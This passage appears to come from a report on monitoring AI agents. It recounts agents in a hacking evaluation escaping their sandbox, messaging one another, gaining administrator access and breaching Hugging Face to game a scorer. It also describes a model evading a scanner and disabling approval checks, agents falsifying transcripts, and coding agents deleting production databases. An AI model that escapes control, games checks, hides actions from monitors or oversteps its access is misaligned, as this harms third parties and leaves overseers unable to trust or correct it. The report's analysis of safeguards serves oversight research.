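| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to exchange messages. | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service. | At about this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message exchange, and some forbidden internet access. |
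| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network, which set off a security alert. | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found the message exchange. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the package service. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They closed the known holes and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. |
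| 7–8 July | Agents found a new way to the internet and set up a new message exchange. | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | No response |
| 19 July | Agents' unusual use of credentials set off another alert. | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's responders connected the attack with their own agents on 20 July.

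The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message exchange, of which about 700 joined the attack. Within hours they had worked out how to generate answers to the test, so they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

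The attack died down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR could not establish why. According to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), the investigators' best guess is that OpenAI shut down those tests without realising what the agents were doing.

### What was present and what was absent

OpenAI had some monitoring through its network and security tools, which raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. These tools could detect a scan or an unusual use of credentials, but they did not track what an agent was trying to achieve. This limitation may explain the decision on 27 June, since a network scan isn't obviously alarming in a test of hacking skill.

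OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' actions and their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", which included the ExploitGym runs.

The third missing layer was the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. These include the classifiers, instructions that tell an agent to stay within bounds, and "auto-review", a model that checks risky tool calls before they run. Switching off the classifiers made sense because a check that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking. But an after-the-fact monitor could have checked for agents leaving the sandbox without affecting their scores.

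People also failed to act on what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and June. According to OpenAI, one team had seen the message exchange in May and responders had traced it again in June, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. Any monitor would have sent its alarms to the same organisation.

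The restart on 7 July shows the limits of repairing isolation without adding a monitor. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. They used flaws that nobody had known of, so no reviewer could have listed them beforehand.

A reviewer could still have noticed other dangers in the configuration. Every sandbox with access to the package service was one step from the internet, and many agents shared a login. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment. ExploitGym's creators had also suggested that some tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Removing them before the run might have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for another way.

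A monitor can become a target. Axios reports that on 19 July the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Schneider's assumption that a program cannot tamper with its monitor nearly failed in this case.

### OpenAI's two claims about what would have worked

OpenAI has since tested its newer safeguards on records of the incident, and it makes two claims:

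- If its present monitor of agents' reasoning had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

The claim about an early alert is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and called this "arguably unauthorized". Hundreds of agents were also active for days, and a monitor needed to catch only one to raise an alarm.

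However, when OpenAI searched its old records, it improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. It doesn't say whether its claim is about the improved monitor. If it is, the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different kind of misconduct.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so honest work on them can look much like an intrusion, and METR says the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about 1% of 20,000 runs, they would get 200 false pages and might well dismiss a real one, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's production classifiers would have marked ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but that means little because they would presumably have marked the honest answers too.

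A page "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could still have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's records put the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, but about 44 hours earlier, at 08:30 on 9 July, agents had already broken into an application the customer was running on Modal. OpenAI does not say when the page would have gone out. Agents had been on the internet since the start of 8 July, so a monitor that caught this immediately would have given about three days' warning of the Hugging Face theft.

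Someone also has to stop the run after being paged. On 27 June a human responder had two weeks' warning and knew that agents were exchanging messages, but the run continued. OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to severe alerts, so its staff might act differently today. Replaying old records cannot test whether they would.

Whether flagging "most" dangerous actions is enough depends on what happens after a flag. If auto-review catches 60% of them and an agent attempts five, the chance that all five go unflagged is about 1%, assuming the misses are independent. An alarm that stops the whole evaluation on the first flag would therefore work well. If the system blocks only the flagged calls, the agent can still carry out the other 40%, and any success can spread to hundreds of other agents through their messages. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how it chose them. Because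 this was a replay, live agents might also have behaved differently once blocked.

Kahn doubts that monitoring an agent's reasoning is an effective defence. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, who found that the AI models they used to analyse the records often missed key details or made mistakes. This is a reason for caution about using AI to reconstruct events, but it is weaker evidence against OpenAI's claim, because working out what 1,200 agents did over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is somewhere it should not be.

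A change in the models may matter more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found, in its own evaluations of Astra, its next major model, that the chain of thought can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. A monitor that performs well on July's agents, whose chain of thought revealed a lot, may do worse on their successors.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed either claim. METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include checking OpenAI's statements. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but does not say which ones. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to keep about 10% of the agents' logs. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered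 the logs its monitors read.

OpenAI also has a result about instructions rather than monitoring. In a new test based on ExploitGym, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents in July, which makes the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat. If the result holds up, this would be an easy improvement, but other companies' agents have ignored written instructions, with serious consequences.

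### A model in limited, monitored use

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders linked the attack to the company's own agents. The same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model whose internal use it had paused. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored what it did.

In one of the failures that earlier tests had missed, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest rules asked entrants to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a point at which earlier models had given up, and then posted its method publicly.

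OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it. The information posed little danger, but a customer's bank details would have been just as impossible to retract.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so catching this required OpenAI's new monitor, which examines whole runs. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs.

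OpenAI described three of the actions that the new safeguards missed in its replay of past failures, and rated all of them low in severity:

- The model started a second agent with its approval checks turned off, although it did not need to.
- It explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines.
- It issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on one machine, but the command timed out.

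The last of these was harmless partly by luck, and the first weakened a safeguard. An outside reviewer might have rated them more severely. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

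| | Long-running model | ExploitGym agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Limited internal use | Tens of thousands of agents in July |
| Monitoring of actions and reasoning | Present from the start, later extended to whole runs | None |
| Response to early failures | OpenAI paused access | The run continued after the alert of 27 June |
| Work before the restart | New tests, further training, a new monitor, and a replay of past failures | Repairs to known security holes |
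| After the restart | No serious circumvention seen in several weeks | Internet access within about a day, and the Hugging Face breach within four days |

The dates suggest that OpenAI already had a working monitor for whole runs when it restarted ExploitGym on 7 July. It had not decided to use such a monitor on those tests. An organisation can easily make the same mistake if it judges its readiness by the team with the best monitoring. For example, a company might watch its billing agent closely but forget the copy that its developers run on test accounts.

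The comparison is not a fair test of monitoring. ExploitGym's agents were told to hack, some had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards. The long-running model had fewer users and its work was more ordinary, so it might have done less harm even without a monitor. Its case does support the order of steps OpenAI took. Limited access kept the first failures small, monitoring made them visible, and OpenAI did not widen access until it had tested the fix on those failures.

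### Incidents at other organisations

Two incidents involved deleted databases, one led to exposed data, and one involved tests much like OpenAI's.

| Case | Review before the action | Monitoring during the run | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written instructions, ignored; access far too broad | None reported | Deleted production database, later recovered |
| Replit user, July 2025 | Instruction to wait for approval, ignored | None reported | Deleted live database |
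| Meta, March 2026 | No approval for the agent's post; an employee then acted on its advice | None reported | Internal data open to unauthorised staff for almost two hours |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Isolation, wrongly configured | Insufficient; a later review found the incidents | Unauthorised access at three organisations |

An AI coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token for Railway, the cloud host for the database, on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume that held the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

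The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its design did not make the right choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used the programming interface, which was meant for trusted scripts and deleted volumes immediately.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder of PocketOS blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway did not ask for confirmation and stored backups on the same volume as the data. Railway says it also keeps backups at another site. It recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware also reports, extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

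An after-the-fact monitor would have had nine seconds to act. An inline monitor might have stopped the deletion, since nobody had requested it. A token limited to the task would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent found no other token, and the 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. This statement is poor evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible confession without access to what drove its earlier behaviour.

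The Replit case shows the same weakness in written instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out. The agent did this during a freeze on changes and despite Lemkin's explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval. Unlike an approval prompt, the instruction relied on the agent to stop itself.

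The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes how a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on the company's forum without permission. By following its advice, the colleague made internal systems holding company and user data accessible to employees who had no right to see them. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

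Meta said that nobody had misused the data. A spokesperson stressed that the agent made no technical changes itself, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. That is true, but the agent contributed to the incident by giving incorrect advice in a forum post, which a monitor that looked only for dangerous commands would have missed. The employee had a chance to review the advice before acting on it, and missed the error. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems, so the agent may not have been the only cause.

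Anthropic's case is the most similar to OpenAI's. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that the damage included access to a production database and the publication of a malicious software package.

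Anthropic had the transcripts, but nobody recognised the incidents until trouble at another company prompted a search. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. According to Kahn, it also added real-time classifiers to stop models from escaping test environments.

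As at OpenAI, the testers were using models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that this allows accurate measurement, and says the company has asked outside testers to commit to a set of safe practices. Like OpenAI, Anthropic claims in hindsight that its production safeguards would have helped, in this case by adding a layer of defence that these incidents lacked. This claim is more modest than OpenAI's, since it describes another chance to stop the agent rather than a warning by a particular time.

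### How often such failures happen

These cases don't show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but nobody has counted the total number of agent runs, including those that caused no damage.

Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But those runs tested hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the review may have missed other incidents, so the rate can't be applied to an agent that repairs invoices.

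The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A deleted database is hard to miss, but a leak may never be noticed, especially if nobody monitors the agent. Companies that search their records, as Anthropic did, will report more incidents than companies that don't, even if their agents behave better. When a monitor blocks a bad tool call, there is usually nothing to report, and published successes tend to come from the monitor's maker.

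The lack of adequate monitoring in nearly every case here is therefore weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm than it looks. If nine in ten agents ran without a monitor, about nine in ten incidents would involve unmonitored agents even if monitoring had no effect. To tell whether monitoring helps, a researcher would need to know how many agents run with and without it, and how often each group causes harm.

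## Surveys of organisations whose agents are not monitored

Several companies that sell tools for controlling agents have paid for surveys of how many agents run unmonitored and how many organisations have had an incident. The best-known figure comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the services they connect to. It announced that nearly half (about 1.5 million) of the three million agents at large British and American firms were ungoverned.

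Four other surveys cover similar topics. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, ran one for Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents and limiting their access. The consulting firm Deloitte asked about agents in a wider survey on AI. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) presents a study supported by Rubrik, a data-recovery company. Sekuj's *New Monte Carlo Research* (2026) describes a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells tools for tracing what agents do.

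| Survey and sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, for itself | December 2025 | 750 senior technology staff at US and UK firms with at least 250 employees | Share of agents not actively monitored or secured | 47% or 53%, depending on the account |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Whether they had discovered unknown agents in the past year | 82% had |
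| Deloitte, for itself | Published January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | Whether they have a mature governance model for agents | 21% do |
| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | December 2025 to January 2026 | 804 executives in nine countries, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million | Whether they have full visibility into their agents | About two-thirds do not |
| Monte Carlo, for itself | Published April 2026 | 260 engineers and managers at firms with at least 1,000 employees | Whether they deployed agents faster than teams were prepared to support | 64% did |

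The announcements paraphrase these questions, and small changes of wording could move the answers a long way.

### 47% or 53%

According to Gravitee's press release, 47% of agents are "not actively monitored and not secured", but CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the share at 53%. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’* reports that firms monitor or secure 47% of their agents on average, which also leaves 53% that are neither. Since 47% and 53% add up to 100%, somebody has probably swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

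The press release is more likely to be wrong, since two news accounts of the findings agree on 53%. But Gravitee has continued to use its version. Its *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) gives "unmonitored" shares for five industries, which average 47%. If the press release is wrong, those five figures are probably also shares of monitored agents, mislabelled as unmonitored.

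Gravitee did not count 1.5 million agents. According to CSO Online, it started from government estimates of 8,250 UK and 77,000 US businesses with at least 250 employees. It then multiplied by the average number of agents that its respondents reported, 36.9:

(8,250 + 77,000) × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million agents

Of these, 47% is 1.48 million, which matches the headline, while 53% would be 1.67 million. Gravitee therefore used 47% to calculate the headline figure, but that percentage may still be wrong.

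A few firms with thousands of agents could pull the average of 36.9 far above what is typical. The percentage is also an average that counts every firm equally. Suppose one firm monitors all of its 90 agents and another monitors none of its 10. The average unmonitored share per firm is then 50%, but only 10% of all the agents are unmonitored. Gravitee's total is right only if firms with many agents monitor about the same share as firms with few.

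Gravitee's next survey, in June 2026, produced a more precise-looking total. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) says that respondents reported 7,239,650 agents, and *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the British part as 713,130. The British figure is exactly 8,250 × 86.44, and the remaining 6,526,520 is exactly 77,000 × 84.76, so Gravitee seems to have again multiplied average numbers of agents per firm by the same numbers of firms.

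### Four different gaps

The surveys and the press coverage run together four conditions that can occur separately. The invoice agent shows the difference:

| Condition | Example | Nearest survey figure |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Nobody, and no program, checks what the agent does during a run | 47% or 53% of agents, though the question also covers security |
| No security controls | The agent logs in with a shared password that opens every table | Only 22% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own (Gravitee) |
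| No human approval | The agent reissues invoices without asking anyone | 34% of agents (Gravitee, June 2026) |
| Unknown to the organisation | A developer runs a copy that the security team has never heard of | 82% of organisations found at least one such agent in a year |

Gravitee's main figure combines monitoring and security, but accounts of it differ. The press release describes agents that are neither monitored nor secured. CSO Online's wording could also include agents with narrow permissions but no monitor, which are much less dangerous than agents with neither safeguard.

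The June figure of 2.4 million agents "without human oversight" counts agents that Gravitee classes as fully autonomous, meaning that they can decide and act without approval. An agent running in Claude Code's auto mode could meet that definition even though a classifier checks its commands. An organisation that replaces approval prompts with a good monitor could therefore increase the number of agents reported as having no human oversight.

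In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered unknown agents during the past year, and half of those had done so more than once. The press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown once the security team finds it. A single forgotten script is enough for a large company to answer yes, while a company that never looks for such agents will answer no.

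Organisations also differ in how closely they monitor agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the alliance's summary of the same survey, describes monitoring as largely periodic (59%). Periodic checks find harm only after it has happened. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks the action, while 38% said it requires human approval and 24% said it logs the action.

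LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which drew 1,340 responses in late 2025, seems to contradict these findings. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some form of observability and 71.5% could trace an agent's individual steps. However, LangChain counted organisations rather than agents, so a company that traces one agent in ten answers yes. Its respondents also differed from Gravitee's, with 63% working in technology and about half at companies with fewer than 100 people.

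An organisation can have observability but only keep logs that nobody reads. Only 44.8% of LangChain's respondents with agents in production ran online evaluations, which judge an agent's performance on live work. These evaluations are closer to monitoring than keeping logs is, although many probably look for poor answers rather than harmful actions. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium in which 38% of organisations monitored prompts, tool calls and outputs end to end, and only 17% monitored what agents send to each other.

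Deloitte's 21% is the share of organisations that say their governance is mature. Its examples of mature governance include rules on which decisions need approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. A company with a good monitor and poor records might reasonably say its governance was not mature, so the figure doesn't show that the other 79% lack monitoring. Gartner (2026), a research company, reports that 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, which is also a judgement about much more than monitoring.

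### Reported incidents

The share of organisations reporting an incident ranges from 47% to 98%:

| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
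| Gravitee, December 2025 | An agent-related security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik, December 2025 to January 2026 | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Gravitee's figure includes firms that only suspected an incident, so it isn't the share of firms that had one. Rubrik's study covered only large companies already running agents, and a "disruptive" incident need not involve security.

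The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are the easiest to compare. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes the earlier one, which had 445 respondents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for it. Chance would not explain the rise from 47% in that survey to 65% in the later one. A real increase could explain some of it, but both surveys asked about the past year, and those years overlap by at least eight months. Differences in the questions or the respondents probably explain much of the gap.

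The chief executive of Zenity, which sponsored the earlier survey, overstated one of its results. In the survey, 53% of organisations said that an agent had exceeded its intended permissions, and 8% said that this never happens. The remaining 39% gave some other answer, and some of them may not have known. The chief executive called such violations routine for "9 in 10 organizations", a figure that includes everyone who did not answer "never".

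### Whether unmonitored agents cause more incidents

These surveys show how common it is for organisations not to monitor their agents. None of them compares incident rates between organisations that monitor their agents and those that don't, so they don't show whether a lack of monitoring leads to more incidents.

The nearest comparison is a survey on permissions by Teleport (2026), which sells access controls. The survey drew on interviews with 205 security and platform leaders. Digitalisation World's *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* says that 76% of organisations whose AI systems had too much access reported an incident, against 17% of those that enforced the minimum necessary. This supports reviewing permissions before an agent runs. But investigations after incidents often reveal excess access, so having an incident may have led some respondents to describe their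 systems as over-privileged. The survey also covered more than agents, since its definition of AI included compliance automation and incident detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

Monte Carlo found that where engineering alone was accountable for an agent's failures, 63% of the engineers had discovered unauthorised access by an agent, compared with 39% where engineering and management shared responsibility. Organisations with shared responsibility also deployed more slowly, which may explain part of the difference.

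Gravitee's industry figures suggest different conclusions about monitoring depending on whether the disputed "unmonitored" label is correct. Healthcare has the lowest "unmonitored" share, 42%, and the highest reported incident rate, over 90%. If the label is correct, the industry that monitors most has the highest incident rate, but if it is reversed, healthcare monitors least, which seems to favour monitoring. Neither conclusion would be safe, because the incident rates are so close together, at 87.3% in transport and 88.7% in financial services.

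Even a direct comparison could mislead, because organisations without monitoring notice fewer incidents. In this invented example, monitoring halves the true rate:

| | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that had an incident | 40% | 80% |
| Share of those that noticed it | 90% | 30% |
| Organisations that report an incident | 36% | 24% |

A survey would find more incidents among monitored organisations and make monitoring look harmful. A similar effect may explain another Teleport result. Its *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found an incident rate of 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest. Teleport concludes that confidence doesn't predict safety, but some organisations may be confident because they can see what their systems do, which would also help them notice incidents. Confident organisations may also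 use more AI.

### What respondents know and what sponsors sell

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents, and 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, so at least half must have said both. Both answers can be true, since a team with good tools will find more hidden agents. However, Token Security's chief executive says in *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) that many security leaders first claim to have visibility and change their answer as the conversation goes deeper, whereas an online questionnaire records only the first answer. These leaders may at first have been thinking of approved systems and forgotten the coding agents on employees' own machines.

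Senior people may be especially unreliable on such details, and Gravitee and Economist Enterprise surveyed mostly or only senior people. In Monte Carlo's survey, 82% of senior engineering leaders said they had clear authority to intervene, but half had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. *Survey finds firms deploy AI agents before ready* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 62% of leaders and 52% of builders said they had automated rollbacks or kill switches. This gap is weak evidence that managers are too optimistic, because chance could produce a gap of that size with only 95 leaders and 165 builders.

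*Governing at Machine Speed* cites a US Government Accountability Office review of AI inventories at 20 federal agencies, which found that only five had comprehensive data on each use. The review covered AI in general, but an agency that can't list its AI systems can hardly say what share of its agents it monitors.

The sponsors' findings tend to match their products. Token Security finds unknown agents, Teleport finds excess access, and Rubrik, which sells a way to undo agents' mistakes, finds that only 30% of organisations have robust and tested ways to do so. Token Security and Zenity each paid for a survey and helped write its questionnaire. This affects which questions people answer and which results reach the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. A Rubrik executive said that the two-thirds of organisations without *full* visibility "cannot tell you what their agents did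 five minutes ago", although an organisation that can trace nine of its ten agents also lacks full visibility.

Companies that sell monitoring tools can benefit from reassuring survey results as well as alarming ones. LangChain sells such tools, and its finding that nearly everyone already has them puts pressure on the companies that don't.

### Two university-led checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a university-led study, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the documentation did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Four agents had no documented way to stop them. The index describes products rather than the organisations that use them, and a customer can add its own monitor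 or ignore the one supplied. However, the findings make a large gap in monitoring plausible without relying on survey respondents' opinions of their own companies.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and concentrated on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems for which respondents gave a step count, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In interviews, some teams described agents that could only read data, or that proposed actions for an engineer to carry out. If Gravitee's unmonitored agents are mostly like these, far fewer than 1.5 million are acting unchecked.

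Pan and colleagues warn that their sample probably over-represents their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025, before agents commonly ran for many hours, and did not measure what share of agents had a monitor. Their results still suggest that an unmonitored agent is not necessarily unsupervised, because in many of these systems a person was reviewing the work. The risk rises if an organisation removes that person without adding monitoring.

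## How the order of the steps changes the risk

The surveys leave open whether monitoring reduces incidents, but a simple model can show what the catch rates measured in experiments imply about the order of the change. The model is this report's own calculation, not a published result. It uses four quantities:

- *r* is the share of dangerous actions that review catches.
- *c* is the monitor's coverage.
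- *m* is the monitor's catch rate, the share of the dangerous actions it sees that it flags (one minus its miss rate).
- *s* is the share of those catches that come in time to prevent the harm.

"Dangerous actions" here means those that permissions and sandboxes have not stopped. With neither review nor monitoring, all of them get through. Review alone lets through a fraction 1 − *r* of them, and monitoring alone lets through 1 − *cms*.

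### How much coverage a monitor needs

Monitoring alone does as well as review alone when *cms* = *r*, so the break-even coverage is

*c* = *r* / (*ms*)

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. An inline monitor blocks a command before it runs, so *s* = 1, and the break-even coverage is 0.136 / 0.89, or about 15%. A monitor that covered 15% of the billing agent's actions would therefore stop as many dangerous actions as a clerk who approved prompts the way these testers did. The break-even coverage is this low mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands.

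The result depends heavily on the monitor's catch rate. In the table, *r* stays at 13.6% and *m* comes from tests on AmPermBench, the benchmark of vague requests.

| Monitor and test | Catch rate | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's dangerous commands | 89% | 15% |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 46% | 30% |
| Auto mode, April 2026, only the changes it checked | 30% | 46% |
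| Qwen Code, November 2026 | 20% | 68% |
| Auto mode, April 2026, all harmful changes | 19% | 72% |
| Codex, November 2026 | 7% | None |

The 72% figure combines results from different tests, so it only illustrates how sensitive the model is. It also counts some failures twice, because the 19% that Ji and colleagues measured already includes file edits that auto mode never checked, and the model counts those edits again as missing coverage. The 46% figure does not have this double counting. Even full coverage would not be enough for Codex, because its checker caught a smaller share than the testers did.

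People might also catch less than 13.6% on vague requests, which often don't reveal what targets are off limits. That would lower every break-even figure from AmPermBench. The break-even would fall to between 15% and 18% with the catch rates that Yang and colleagues measured when the permitted scope was stated.

The more harmful requests reviewers refuse, the more coverage a monitor needs to match them. With the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, volunteers refused 75.8% of harmful requests. A monitor with auto mode's catch rate would need about 85% coverage to match that.

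Late alarms also raise the break-even coverage. If half of a monitor's detections come too late, the break-even rises from 15% to about 31%. If fewer than about 15% of detections come in time, even full coverage is not enough. In OpenAI's ExploitGym case, it took eleven days after the agents' first break-in at another company to discover whose agents they were, which was too late to prevent any of the early harm.

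### What people add to a monitor

Running both layers helps only if each catches some of what the other misses. The overlap can be calculated from figures Anthropic published. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people missed, and people blocked six that it missed. People blocked 143 in total, so both must have blocked 137, which leaves 110 that neither blocked.

| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
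|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught six of auto mode's 116 misses, or about 5%. If people and auto mode had failed independently, people would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100, provided each command counts as a separate test. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

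Researchers who study layered defences have long warned about such shared failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the extreme case, in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures among automated checks on agent actions, using 560 actions that a check should have blocked:

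| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| A set of fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules and the judges failed on the same commands more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happened even though the rules match patterns in the text of a command, and so probably fail for different reasons than a language model does. Yang did not test any human reviewers.

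Two checks can fail on the same cases even if they work differently. Yang cites a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make separately built programs fail on the same ones. Some of Anthropic's commands may have been harder for both people and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

People would have added little even if they had failed independently of auto mode. About 95 in 1,000 dangerous commands would still have passed both, compared with the actual 104. A more accurate second check can add much more, even when its failures are correlated with the first's. In Yang's test, the second AI judge caught about half of the first one's misses, and the rules caught 88% of a judge's misses. These percentages come from different actions than Anthropic's 5%, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a company replacing approval prompts should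 consider adding rules as well as a classifier.

A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rules missed a fifth fewer actions, but every panel of three judges had already caught the actions that the new pack caught. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of the actions still caught two or three that each panel had missed. Six commands out of 1,053 is a similarly small number, though not zero.

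### The three orders compared

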